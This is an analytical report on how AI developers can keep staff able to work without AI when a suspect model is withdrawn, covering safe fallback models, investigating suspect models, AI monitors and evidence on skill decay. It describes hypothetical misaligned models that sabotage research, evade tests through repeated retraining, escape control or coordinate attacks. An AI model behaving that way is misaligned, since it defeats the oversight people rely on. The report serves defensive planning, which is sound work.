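These doubts affect the three kinds of withdrawal very differently. When access is lost through an outage or an order, nobody suspects the older model, so the objection to a human reserve holds almost completely. If the AI has been compromised, a developer can remove much of the doubt by keeping a verified copy of an older model on separate systems, which is probably cheaper than keeping many researchers' skills current. Suspected misalignment is harder to prepare for, because nobody knows in advance which training data or methods will turn out to be at fault.

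Someone also has to examine and approve the fallback model before others rely on it. Neither the suspect model nor the fallback itself can do this, so even a developer that expects to use a fallback in every withdrawal needs a few people who can examine a model without AI help.

### The proposal for tested safe fallbacks

Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require companies that provide AI services to have a tested way of switching off a dangerous model and moving its work to something safer, without badly disrupting the people who depend on it. Hospitals already face a similar requirement to keep backup power. But a hospital generator comes on when the mains supply fails, while a company might deliberately trigger a safe fallback when the AI model is still working.

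Each plan would cover one model in one use. Suppose a company uses an AI model to watch its network for attacks, and the model's developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack together. The developer sends the company a fallback notice and redirects its requests to an older model, with instructions rewritten to suit it. The company brings in on-call security staff to watch the network alongside the older model. The newer model returns after people have stopped the threat, analysed it and fixed the cause.

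The argument for regulation is that companies will otherwise prepare too little. A developer that leaves a doubtful model running keeps the revenue, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. With tested fallbacks, a developer would lose less by switching the model off, and so would be more likely to do it. Fallbacks might also make it easier for developers to agree on a joint slowdown.

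The proposal is tentative and leaves open the hard question of what to fall back on. It suggests weaker, trustworthy models as a first answer and allows for systems without AI. In a developer's own research, people would still have to notice the problem, decide that it justifies a switch, watch the weaker model more closely and repair the fault. The switch could take minutes, but the repair might take months.

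Without waiting for a regulator, planners can adopt the proposal's requirement that a fallback work in each particular use. A developer can't just name an older model and assume that every internal tool will run with it. Agents that launch training runs, for example, may depend on abilities or interfaces that the older model lacks. Staff should test the fallback on real tasks while the newest model is still available for comparison.

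### What researchers did when OpenAI restricted Astra

When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, work moved to other models. In the week after August 7, the computing power OpenAI gave to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, having already declined after the July shutdown. The amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI calculates offset about 85% of the fall and left the total almost unchanged. OpenAI's published figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed.

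The three percentages also imply that Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the computing power before the restriction and about a tenth in the week after it, while the total fell by only about 2%. If A is the computing power for Astra-class models before the restriction and O is the power for all other models, then the rise in other work (0.172 × O) equals 85% of the fall in Astra work (0.85 × 0.592 × A), so O is about 2.9 times A.

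Moving the work was fairly easy. Other models already used about three-quarters of the power, so researchers had plenty of experiments that could use more. OpenAI treats the figures as consistent with researchers switching to other models. Some of the fall in Astra work may also have come from the end of OpenAI's security tests, which made up most Astra-class runs until August 6. A restriction on models that used most of the power would be harder to adjust to.

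These figures count the models researchers were studying and training, not the agents that helped with that work. A researcher who moved from an Astra experiment to one on another model could have used the same coding agent for both, and OpenAI's overall use of agents was high that month. Nothing in the data suggests that anyone worked unaided. The episode does suggest that researchers will switch to another permitted model long before they consider working without one, so a developer that wants researchers to practice working unaided will have to arrange it.

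### The work that people must be able to do

Most research can wait during a withdrawal. OpenAI divides research into six phases, borrowed from the research organisation Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A developer can postpone most designing and building for weeks, though it will lose some progress. On the first day, however, someone must watch the runs already in progress or shut them down without losing the results.

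After that, four jobs can't wait and can't be given to a suspect model. An older model may help with parts of them once people have cleared it, but people have to be able to judge its answers.

#### Investigating the suspect model

*Putting up Bumpers* describes what such an investigation could involve. Staff might read logs from reinforcement learning, look through training data and tasks, and test copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They might also run a more detailed version of the test that raised the alarm, or design small experiments to check their explanation. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help them identify the data behind the behaviour. In an easy case, they might fix the problem by redesigning one reward or removing a batch of badly labelled data.

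Much of this work involves running the suspect model to study it. Investigators therefore need an isolated cluster and people who can operate it, even if the company has stopped using the model for everything else. They also need complete records. According to Hindustan Times, outside investigators of the July incident struggled to obtain the full data and couldn't question the model involved. A developer that plans to rely on outsiders instead of its own experts would have to arrange access to the data and the model beforehand.

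#### Securing the systems

Staff have to remove the model's access to code, passwords and computing power, and then check that nothing it started is still running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that very little work covers what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. It divides the response into containing the threat and neutralising it, and scales the measures to three classes of severity. For a developer, containment comes first, because people can't safely investigate a system that the suspect model may still be able to change.

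#### Checking past output

Anthropic's essay warns that misaligned models could sabotage work "in ways we fail to notice or unwind". To check for this, people have to find the code, data and research results the models produced and decide which to keep.

Random checks are likely to miss rare sabotage unless reviewers read a very large number of changes. If a model spoiled 1% of its code changes, reviewers who read 300 random changes would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one bad one, assuming they recognise sabotage when they see it. If it spoiled one change in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 for the same chance. Reviewers should therefore start with the code where a single bad change could do the most harm, such as the code that controls permissions, records agents' actions or scores safety tests. Choosing that code takes people who know the codebase well.

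#### Deciding on the model's return

Restoring a model requires evidence that it is safe and someone with the authority to refuse. Developers have bodies that could take this role. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to company leaders and a board committee, while Google DeepMind's policy names several councils that may review a response plan. These bodies depend on staff who can explain the fault without relying on the model's account of it.

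If staff repeatedly retrain and test the model until it passes, each round selects slightly for a model that can evade the tests, as Anthropic's essay points out. The people deciding whether to approve the model should therefore know how many attempts came before the success, and should ideally hold back some tests from the repair process. They may also face heavy pressure to approve it. Redwood worries that a developer could irrationally deploy a model that it knows to be a schemer.

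Staff get more practice in some of these jobs than in others. OpenAI reports that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its models, and that high-level planning remains a minimal share of what its agents write. But the agents took on notably more technical help and monitoring of runs between January and August. Senior staff probably still get enough practice at making decisions, so a reserve should concentrate on the technical work behind those decisions.

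### When the monitors are AI models too

AI models now help monitor AI systems as well as doing some of the research. In August, OpenAI began using AI systems to examine its models' reasoning during training for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to evade safeguards. The trade news site Forkast reported that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that spent on running the supervised models. OpenAI also uses AI to check for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, through a system similar to its internal one.

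A broad withdrawal could therefore remove the monitors together with the agents. If a developer no longer trusts any of its recent models, it can't trust one of them to report on another. People could read a sample of the reasoning, but they couldn't read everything a large training run produces or raise an alarm within OpenAI's 30-minute limit. The developer would then have to stop training, which is the safer choice, or continue with much less supervision when it had most reason to be careful.

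Stopping large training runs would also reduce the reserve's work, since nobody would have to watch them. But the developer would lose training progress as well as research assistance, and its managers would feel more pressure to restore the models quickly. A developer can reduce that pressure by keeping a separate monitor that has as little as possible in common with the models it watches. The monitor could be quite weak, since a model that can't do research may still recognise an agent trying to copy a password. A developer with money for only one independently built and stored fallback might do better to make it a monitor than a research assistant.

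### How long a reserve stays useful

Redwood's essay also argues that as AI models become more capable, avoiding deference to them on more and more decisions becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible", which is a more basic problem for a human reserve. Redwood defines full deference as letting AI models do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It suggests that the first models fit for this role might run at more than 30 times human speed. A company that insisted on human work would fall behind those that didn't.

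If this is right, the reserve will eventually add almost nothing to research output. If g reached 30, then by the formula used earlier for lost output, staff who had kept every skill would produce about two days' worth of normal research in a 13-week withdrawal, and no developer would keep a large team to produce so little.

The reserve could stay useful in an investigation for longer. Redwood expects a period of partial deference, in which developers rely on AI models for some tasks while people still do others, such as making strategic choices. People can then still understand a good deal of what the models do, and withdrawal is still possible. Redwood also mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately before they defer, and a reserve is meant for the case where that assumption is wrong.

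A human reserve would lose even this use if models became too capable for people to investigate, or if a developer could no longer switch them off. Redwood expects that safeguards that work even against a hostile model will become infeasible once models are capable enough. The reserve is therefore best planned as a temporary measure. With each new generation of models, managers could check whether its members can still find and explain a serious fault. If they can't, the money for keeping them in practice might do more good if spent on independent monitors or slower development.

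The argument depends partly on competition, which can change. Freedom Bunker reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, with progress beyond them depending on developers' ability to understand how their models behave. Under such limits, a company that kept people involved would fall less far behind competitors, and a reserve would stay useful for longer. Redwood also mentions a pause of several decades in which people do the alignment research, though it considers this harder to achieve. A developer entering such a pause would need far more unaided researchers than any incident would require.

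### What developers have published about their plans

Outsiders can judge developers' fallbacks only to a limited extent from their published policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) recorded no public plan from Anthropic or OpenAI for keeping a misaligned model from doing harm. In its policy at that time, Anthropic promised that once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use once a model reached the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. One possible safeguard was an AI monitor that supervises agents, but a broad withdrawal of AI could remove that monitor.

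More companies have published conditions for stopping a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted nine policies that set conditions for halting deployment plans. But a developer can halt a release and still let its own researchers use the model every day. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November, in a remark quoted by Freedom Bunker.

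Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless paused several kinds of work that summer and autumn. A company with only a weak written promise may therefore still stop work, and its staff may then have to improvise. A usable plan would name the fallback model for each important task, the separate systems that can run it, the people who would clear it for use, and the work that stops if they can't.

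## Measuring what staff can still do without AI

A withdrawal plan that names people to trace a failed run or clear a fallback model will work only if those people can still do the work. Managers can check this by giving staff sample tasks to do without AI and comparing the results with a baseline, a record of how people performed earlier on the same kind of work without AI.

Managers first list where AI is used in the work. They then choose sample tasks for each phase of research, have staff do them without AI, and compare the time and quality with the baseline. A developer without a baseline should record one as soon as it can.

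### Listing where AI enters the work

A developer can organise its list by the six phases of research that OpenAI borrowed from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides these phases into more than sixty tasks. The run phase, for example, covers monitoring training runs, operating hardware clusters and keeping finished models available to users. O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs, and Epoch wanted something similar but far more detailed for AI research.

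Epoch's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they think current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. At 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the list a first attempt and acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective.

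A developer can rate its own teams on this scale, but the ratings describe who does the work now, while a reserve depends on who could do it without AI. Two teams might both rate 4 for tracing failed runs, although engineers on one team did it by hand last month and nobody on the other ever has. For each task, the list should therefore also record who last did it without AI, when, and how soon someone would have to do it if AI were withdrawn.

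Usage logs are a quick way to start the list, but they are incomplete. OpenAI classified its agents' work by counting tokens, the units of text a model produces, and its figures cover most but not all agent use. Token counts also measure how much text agents produce rather than how much staff depend on them. An agent that rewrites a set of tests produces far more text than one that tells an engineer which setting crashed a job, yet the engineer may find the short answer much harder to do without. Staff can also inflate the counts. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use after employees ran agents excessively to game it, according to The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026).

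Some uses of AI are easy to miss because nobody thinks of them as delegating research:

- Code review: engineers who write their own code may rely on an AI reviewer to catch their mistakes, as Anthropic's do.
- Search: a tool that finds internal documents or old experiments may run on a model.
- Troubleshooting: a researcher who takes infrastructure problems to agents, as many at OpenAI seem to, may be able to do every listed task and still get stuck at the first fault.

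One easy way to find these uses is to have someone from each team work without AI for a day and note each time they would have used it.

### Choosing and running the sample tasks

The table lists one suggested task for each phase and places where AI help may go unnoticed. A developer should replace these tasks with its own and prioritize work that can't wait during a withdrawal.

| Phase | Where AI may go unnoticed | Sample task to do unaided |
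|---|---|---|
| Decide | Summaries that managers read before choosing | Rank five proposed experiments from the raw results so far |
| Design | Literature searches, suggested controls | Design an experiment that separates two explanations of a fault |
| Build | Autocomplete, code review, generated tests | Change the training code and get it through human review |
| Run | Alerts, log searches, automatic restarts | Find and fix a fault planted in a small training job |
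| Analyse | Plotting scripts, summaries of logs | Explain an odd result from stored records |
| Communicate | Drafts and status updates | Write a handover that another engineer can act on |

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools used some rules that would also suit a test of what staff can do without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), developers defined each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. The researchers then measured how long the task took. If they had counted lines of code instead, AI could have raised the count just by writing longer code.

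Staff also need to know exactly what "AI off" means. Becker and colleagues banned all generative AI, including autocomplete that uses language models. They allowed simpler autocomplete and ordinary search engines, even though some search engines use AI internally. Developers usually recorded their screens, and the researchers found three breaches of the ban in 54 recordings. A company should expect a few breaches too, mostly from habit. Its rules should match the kind of withdrawal it is planning for. Engineers who lose access to one supplier's models can still use a public search engine, but those working on isolated machines after a compromise may not have one.

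#### Testing judgement separately from coding

When an experiment goes badly, managers can find it hard to tell whether the design or the code was at fault. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill in designing experiments and interpreting their results, separated the two. In it, 24 experts described their experiments in words, and an AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The experts were free to choose each next experiment but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

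This measure compares people by how much computing each needs to reach a given score. Someone who needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that takes another person 40 counts as twice as good. A developer could use the measure to compare its staff with their earlier results, as long as every test uses the same coding agent, because a better agent would change the scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn have not released their eight tasks, so a developer would have to write its own. They estimate that each task took about 30 hours to design and build. A good score would show that someone can still design and interpret experiments, but not that they could get one running after AI is withdrawn, because an agent did all the coding.

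#### Judging quality

Measuring only how long staff take can mislead if they cut corners when they work without AI. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI agents can reproduce published research, also scores partly finished work. It divides each paper into small pass-or-fail requirements, weights them by importance and averages the results. Graders check separately whether the code looks right, runs and produces the expected result. These checks can show a planner whether someone who failed has trouble writing code or running it.

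This approach takes a lot of time. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on the requirements for each paper, and found that an expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt. Most sample tasks need only a short list of requirements and a reviewer who doesn't know whether the work is from the unaided test.

### Recording a baseline early

The best baseline dates from before agents took over the task. A developer may already have useful records in old code histories, project trackers and incident reports. For example, it could give an engineer an old fault they never saw, along with the logs and a copy of the broken system. If the original team worked without agents, the time it took would be the baseline.

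A developer that waits will find this information harder to reconstruct, because people are poor judges of how much AI changes their speed. After METR's 2025 trial, participants believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had added 19%. They were much better at ranking tasks, and those they expected to take longer without AI generally did, with a correlation of 0.59. Staff can therefore help to sort sample tasks by difficulty, but their memories of working without AI are an unreliable baseline.

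A late baseline also hides skill that people have already lost. Suppose an engineer needed 10 hours to trace a certain kind of fault in 2024, needs 15 now and will need 20 next year. A developer that starts measuring now will see the time rise by a third but won't know that it has doubled since 2024.

Unaided tests also take more staff time as AI improves. METR (2026) noted this about controlled trials when it published a survey of technical workers in May. If AI speeds up work by a factor of 12, a task that takes two hours with AI takes 24 hours without it, so each result requires about three working days of someone's time.

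People still supply most of the central ideas at OpenAI, but a developer may need to measure their skill at experimental design sooner than that suggests. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the expert baseline needed about 2.3 times as much computing as the best AI model to reach the same scores, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Their tasks give quick, clear feedback, which real research often lacks. Even so, the result gives researchers a reason to delegate more design work, so a developer should test people's design skills while they still practise them.

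### Using published human times

A developer with no records of its own can use tasks on which other people have already been timed. METR's RE-Bench, for example, contains seven difficult machine-learning engineering tasks, each rated at eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets the pass mark for each task at the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. Staff could spend eight hours on a task without AI and compare their scores with that average.

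Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with shorter tasks to make a collection of 170 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. The shorter tasks are useful for checking many people quickly. In one 56-minute task, for example, a person works out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then writes a program to do it.

These human times have several limits as a baseline for research staff:

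- They leave out failures. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues used only successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes. A developer should compare how many of its staff finish as well as how quickly they do it.
- They come from people who were new to the task. When METR tested some of its own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If a contractor needs 10 hours for a fix, a maintainer might need between about 33 minutes and two hours. A maintainer who now takes five hours would look fast against the contractor while having become at least two and a half times slower.
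- The tasks are tidier than real work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most jobs require people to deal with others and have no automatic measure of success.

PaperBench is a longer test, with published tasks and grading requirements. On three papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. That figure is the best of three attempts, so an average researcher would probably score lower. Before using the score as an unaided baseline, a developer should confirm what AI help the PhDs were allowed.

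Published tasks can show whether people have kept their general engineering skills, but they don't test whether anyone understands a developer's own training code or clusters, so the developer still needs to record its own baseline for those.

### METR's two developer trials

METR's two attempts to measure the effect of AI tools show how quickly unaided work has become hard to measure. Both trials studied open-source developers, so their percentages don't apply to researchers at AI companies. But those companies would probably have the same problems METR had with recruiting people and choosing tasks.

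In the 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks between February and June, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result is now historical, because developers have since replaced those tools. The 110 unaided tasks may be more useful for planning a reserve, as an example of a baseline recorded while people were still used to working alone.

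The trial also shows why task difficulty needs to be recorded before the work begins. Simply comparing average times gave a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using forecasts the developers had made before the coin flip.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

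METR called these results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. METR thinks the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most, so its estimates probably understate the speed-up.

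METR collected results from 57 people when it repeated its study, so The Next Web exaggerated when it reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

#### METR's survey and later plans

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that their project hardly needs. A planner who chooses sample tasks from this year's workload could therefore test staff on work that would not need doing if AI were withdrawn.

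The choice between speed and value also changes g, and therefore the most that a reserve could save. In an eight-day withdrawal, that maximum is about 2.7 days of normal output if g is 3 and four days if g is 2.

Like the polls at Anthropic and OpenAI, the survey recorded what people believe and did not test how they work without AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong developers had been in 2025. METR has suggested several ways to improve its research, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. For a future survey, it suggested taking away some respondents' AI access for a month. An AI developer could learn a lot about its unaided capacity by doing the same with a few of its teams.

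### Avoiding a flattering sample

METR's follow-up was missing some people and tasks, and the same kind of selection would distort a company's test of what its staff can do without AI. Volunteers are likely to be people who still feel comfortable working without it, and if they choose their own tasks, they will tend to pick ones they can manage. Both tendencies make the organisation's unaided capacity look greater than it is. This is an inference from METR's findings, since METR did not study unaided capacity.

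A developer has an advantage over METR because it can make the test part of people's jobs. It should draw names at random from the staff list and tasks at random from its inventory, then record every refusal and unfinished task. The draw should include the heaviest users of agents, because the developer would learn little about other staff by testing only light users. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

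People who refuse to work without AI may still be able to. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. That developer expected to be able to do the work but didn't want to spend the time. In an emergency, many such people would probably manage, though perhaps more slowly than they expect.

Managers should treat the results of people who refuse the test as unknown. Suppose a company invites 40 researchers, 30 agree, and 24 of them finish the task. The pass rate among participants is 80%. The rate for all 40 would be 60% if none of the 10 who refused could do the task, and 85% if all of them could. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 80%.

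Small tests can detect a lost skill more easily than a modest slowdown. Even with 246 tasks, the estimated effect of AI in METR's first trial ranged from 2% to 39%. By contrast, if 10 randomly chosen engineers all fail a task, managers can be 95% confident that no more than about a quarter of their engineers could do it. A few specialists might still be able to, and a reserve may need only a few. Managers should ask who those specialists are and test them specifically, along with the people who would replace them if they were ill or had left.

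### An example with five tasks

Suppose a developer tests four engineers on a small experiment like one they might need when investigating a suspect model. It divides the experiment into five tasks with a limit of 40 hours each. It supplies the inputs for each task, so engineers who can't run the experiment can still analyse results from an old one. The numbers are invented.

| Sample task | Baseline | Engineers who finished | Median unaided time now | Share of baseline speed |
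|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the experiment | 8 hours | 4 of 4 | 10 hours | 80% |
| Build the code | 12 hours | 3 of 4 | 20 hours | 60% |
| Run it on the company's cluster | 10 hours | 0 of 4 | Over 40 hours | 0% |
| Analyse the results | 9 hours | 4 of 4 | 10 hours | 90% |
| Communicate the findings | 5 hours | 4 of 4 | 5 hours | 100% |

The engineers can't complete the experiment, because none of them can get it to run. Their average share of baseline speed is still 66%, which might reassure a manager. The average would rise to 82.5% if someone left out the unfinished task because it has no completion time.

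More practice at the other four tasks wouldn't help. If the engineers returned to full speed on all of them, the average would rise to 80% and they would still have no results. If they instead practised running experiments until they could do it in 20 hours, the whole project would take 65 hours, compared with 44 at baseline, or about two-thirds of their former speed.

The developer could also cover the gap with a fallback model that can launch runs, but only if the withdrawal leaves that model in use. Some investigations could go ahead without a new run, for example if staff only needed to read old logs. Managers should therefore check which tasks each essential job requires before deciding that failing one of those tasks would stop the job.

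An organisation can get good results on every task and still have too few people who can do each one. If only one engineer can start a run, ten projects may need that engineer in the same week. Managers would see the resulting queue only if the whole organisation worked without AI at once.

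## Estimating how fast the ability decays

Testing staff without AI shows what they can do at the time. To rely on the result a year later, a developer also needs to know how much ability its staff will lose in the meantime. No published study appears to have measured this for AI researchers, so planners have to estimate it from evidence on other occupations and allow for the differences.

An organisation can lose unaided capacity in three ways:

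- People lose skill when they stop practising, which psychologists call skill decay.
- Experienced people leave, and their replacements may never have done the work without AI.
- The code and the computing clusters change until few people know how they work.

Estimating these losses separately helps because they need different remedies. Regular practice helps people keep their skill, but it doesn't stop them from resigning or teach them code they have never opened.

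### How quickly people lose a skill they don't use

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from about 50 studies. In a typical study, researchers trained people to a set standard, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. The paper expressed each loss as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. A negative number means people got worse.

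| Time without practice | Number of results | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | Close to 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

These are large losses. At an effect size of −1, the average person after the gap does about as well as someone who ranked 16th from the bottom in a group of 100 just after training. But an effect size doesn't measure what percentage of their skill people kept. Suppose newly trained engineers take 10 hours on average to trace a fault. A loss of one standard deviation raises that average to 12 hours if the standard deviation of their times is 2 hours, and to 15 hours if it is 5.

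This is easy to misread, and Arthur and colleagues seem to have misread it themselves. They write that after more than a year the average participant performed at less than 92% of the earlier level. Their abstract gives the loss after a year as −1.4, slightly more than in the table, which means that about 92% of the newly trained group would outperform the average person after the gap. The 92% is therefore a ranking, not the share of skill that remains.

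The losses in the table don't grow steadily with time. People who had gone one to three months without practice had lost less, on average, than people who had gone a week. This is probably because studies with different gaps tested different tasks, since people are unlikely to regain skill without practice. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The table is good evidence that newly trained people can lose a lot of skill within weeks, but weak evidence for any yearly rate of loss.

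#### What later reviews found

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covered 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimated that accuracy falls at a steady 0.08 standard deviations per month without use, or about 1 per year, and speed at 0.06 per month, or about 0.7 per year. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months.

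If people kept losing skill at the same pace, they would lose their gains in accuracy from training after about 13 months and their gains in speed after about 26 months. Tatel's (2023) dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, used nearly the same data and similarly estimated that people lose their initial gains after one to two and a half years.

Another review found much smaller losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from research relevant to workplaces and found an average effect size of −0.38, compared with the −0.95 that Arthur and colleagues found overall. For gaps longer than a day, the averages ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear straight-line relationship between the length of the gap and the loss. The reviews show that unused skills fade, but a planner can't take a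 precise rate of decay from them.

#### How far this applies to researchers

AI research has more in common with tasks people forgot quickly. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, compared with 0.75 on physical ones. People also lost more on open-ended tasks than on fixed sequences of steps (1.04 compared with 0.71), and more when the test measured accuracy than when it measured speed (1.00 compared with 0.32). These comparisons mix periods without practice of different lengths, which may explain some of the differences.

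People also lost more when the conditions of the second test differed from those of the first, 2.07 standard deviations compared with 0.94 when they were the same. Only four results came from changed conditions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The difference still matters for withdrawing AI assistance, because staff would have to return to old skills with different tools, on systems that have changed since they last worked unaided.

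Researchers' experience should slow the loss. Earlier reviews of skill decay found that people keep a skill longer if they continue practising after they first become proficient. Arthur and colleagues could barely test this, because most of the studies they reviewed had no data on extra practice. About 88% of their results came from laboratories, where participants had usually just learned the task and had far less practice than a senior engineer who spent ten years tracing the causes of failed training runs.

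Supervising agents also keeps part of the skill in use, since engineers still read code every day. The 2025 review covered only skills with a physical component, so some of what it measured matters little for AI research. Experienced researchers therefore probably lose less skill in a year than the people in these studies did, though no evidence shows how much less.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

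Colonoscopy offers better evidence on experienced professionals. A doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, and an AI tool marks possible polyps in the video. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the change with those done in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get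 used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 such examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the study doesn't show that they missed more of the most dangerous growths.

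#### Reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill

The doctors may have been busier in the second period. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The number rose because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tiredness or lack of time could explain the lower rate. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

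The two centres with the highest detection rates before the change also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these centres may have had unusually good results in the first period and then returned to their normal level.

There are two further reasons for doubt in their figures. The doctors did 47% of examinations in the second period without AI, so they had no long gap in practice of the kind that causes skill decay. And even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance. But an AI tool should raise the detection rate, so something else about the second period may have lowered it both with and without AI.

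In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but don't regard it as harmful in itself. They propose that it reflects "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may pay less attention to every frame of the video and more to exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study team replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should establish whether the effect is real.

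How quickly an AI developer's staff could recover depends partly on whether they have lost skill or only changed their habits. Those who have stopped paying close attention might start again within days of losing their agents, but those who have forgotten how to do the work would need longer.

#### A trial that took the AI away again

A Norwegian trial tested experienced doctors after removing the AI completely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

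The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. Three of them did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unassisted work.

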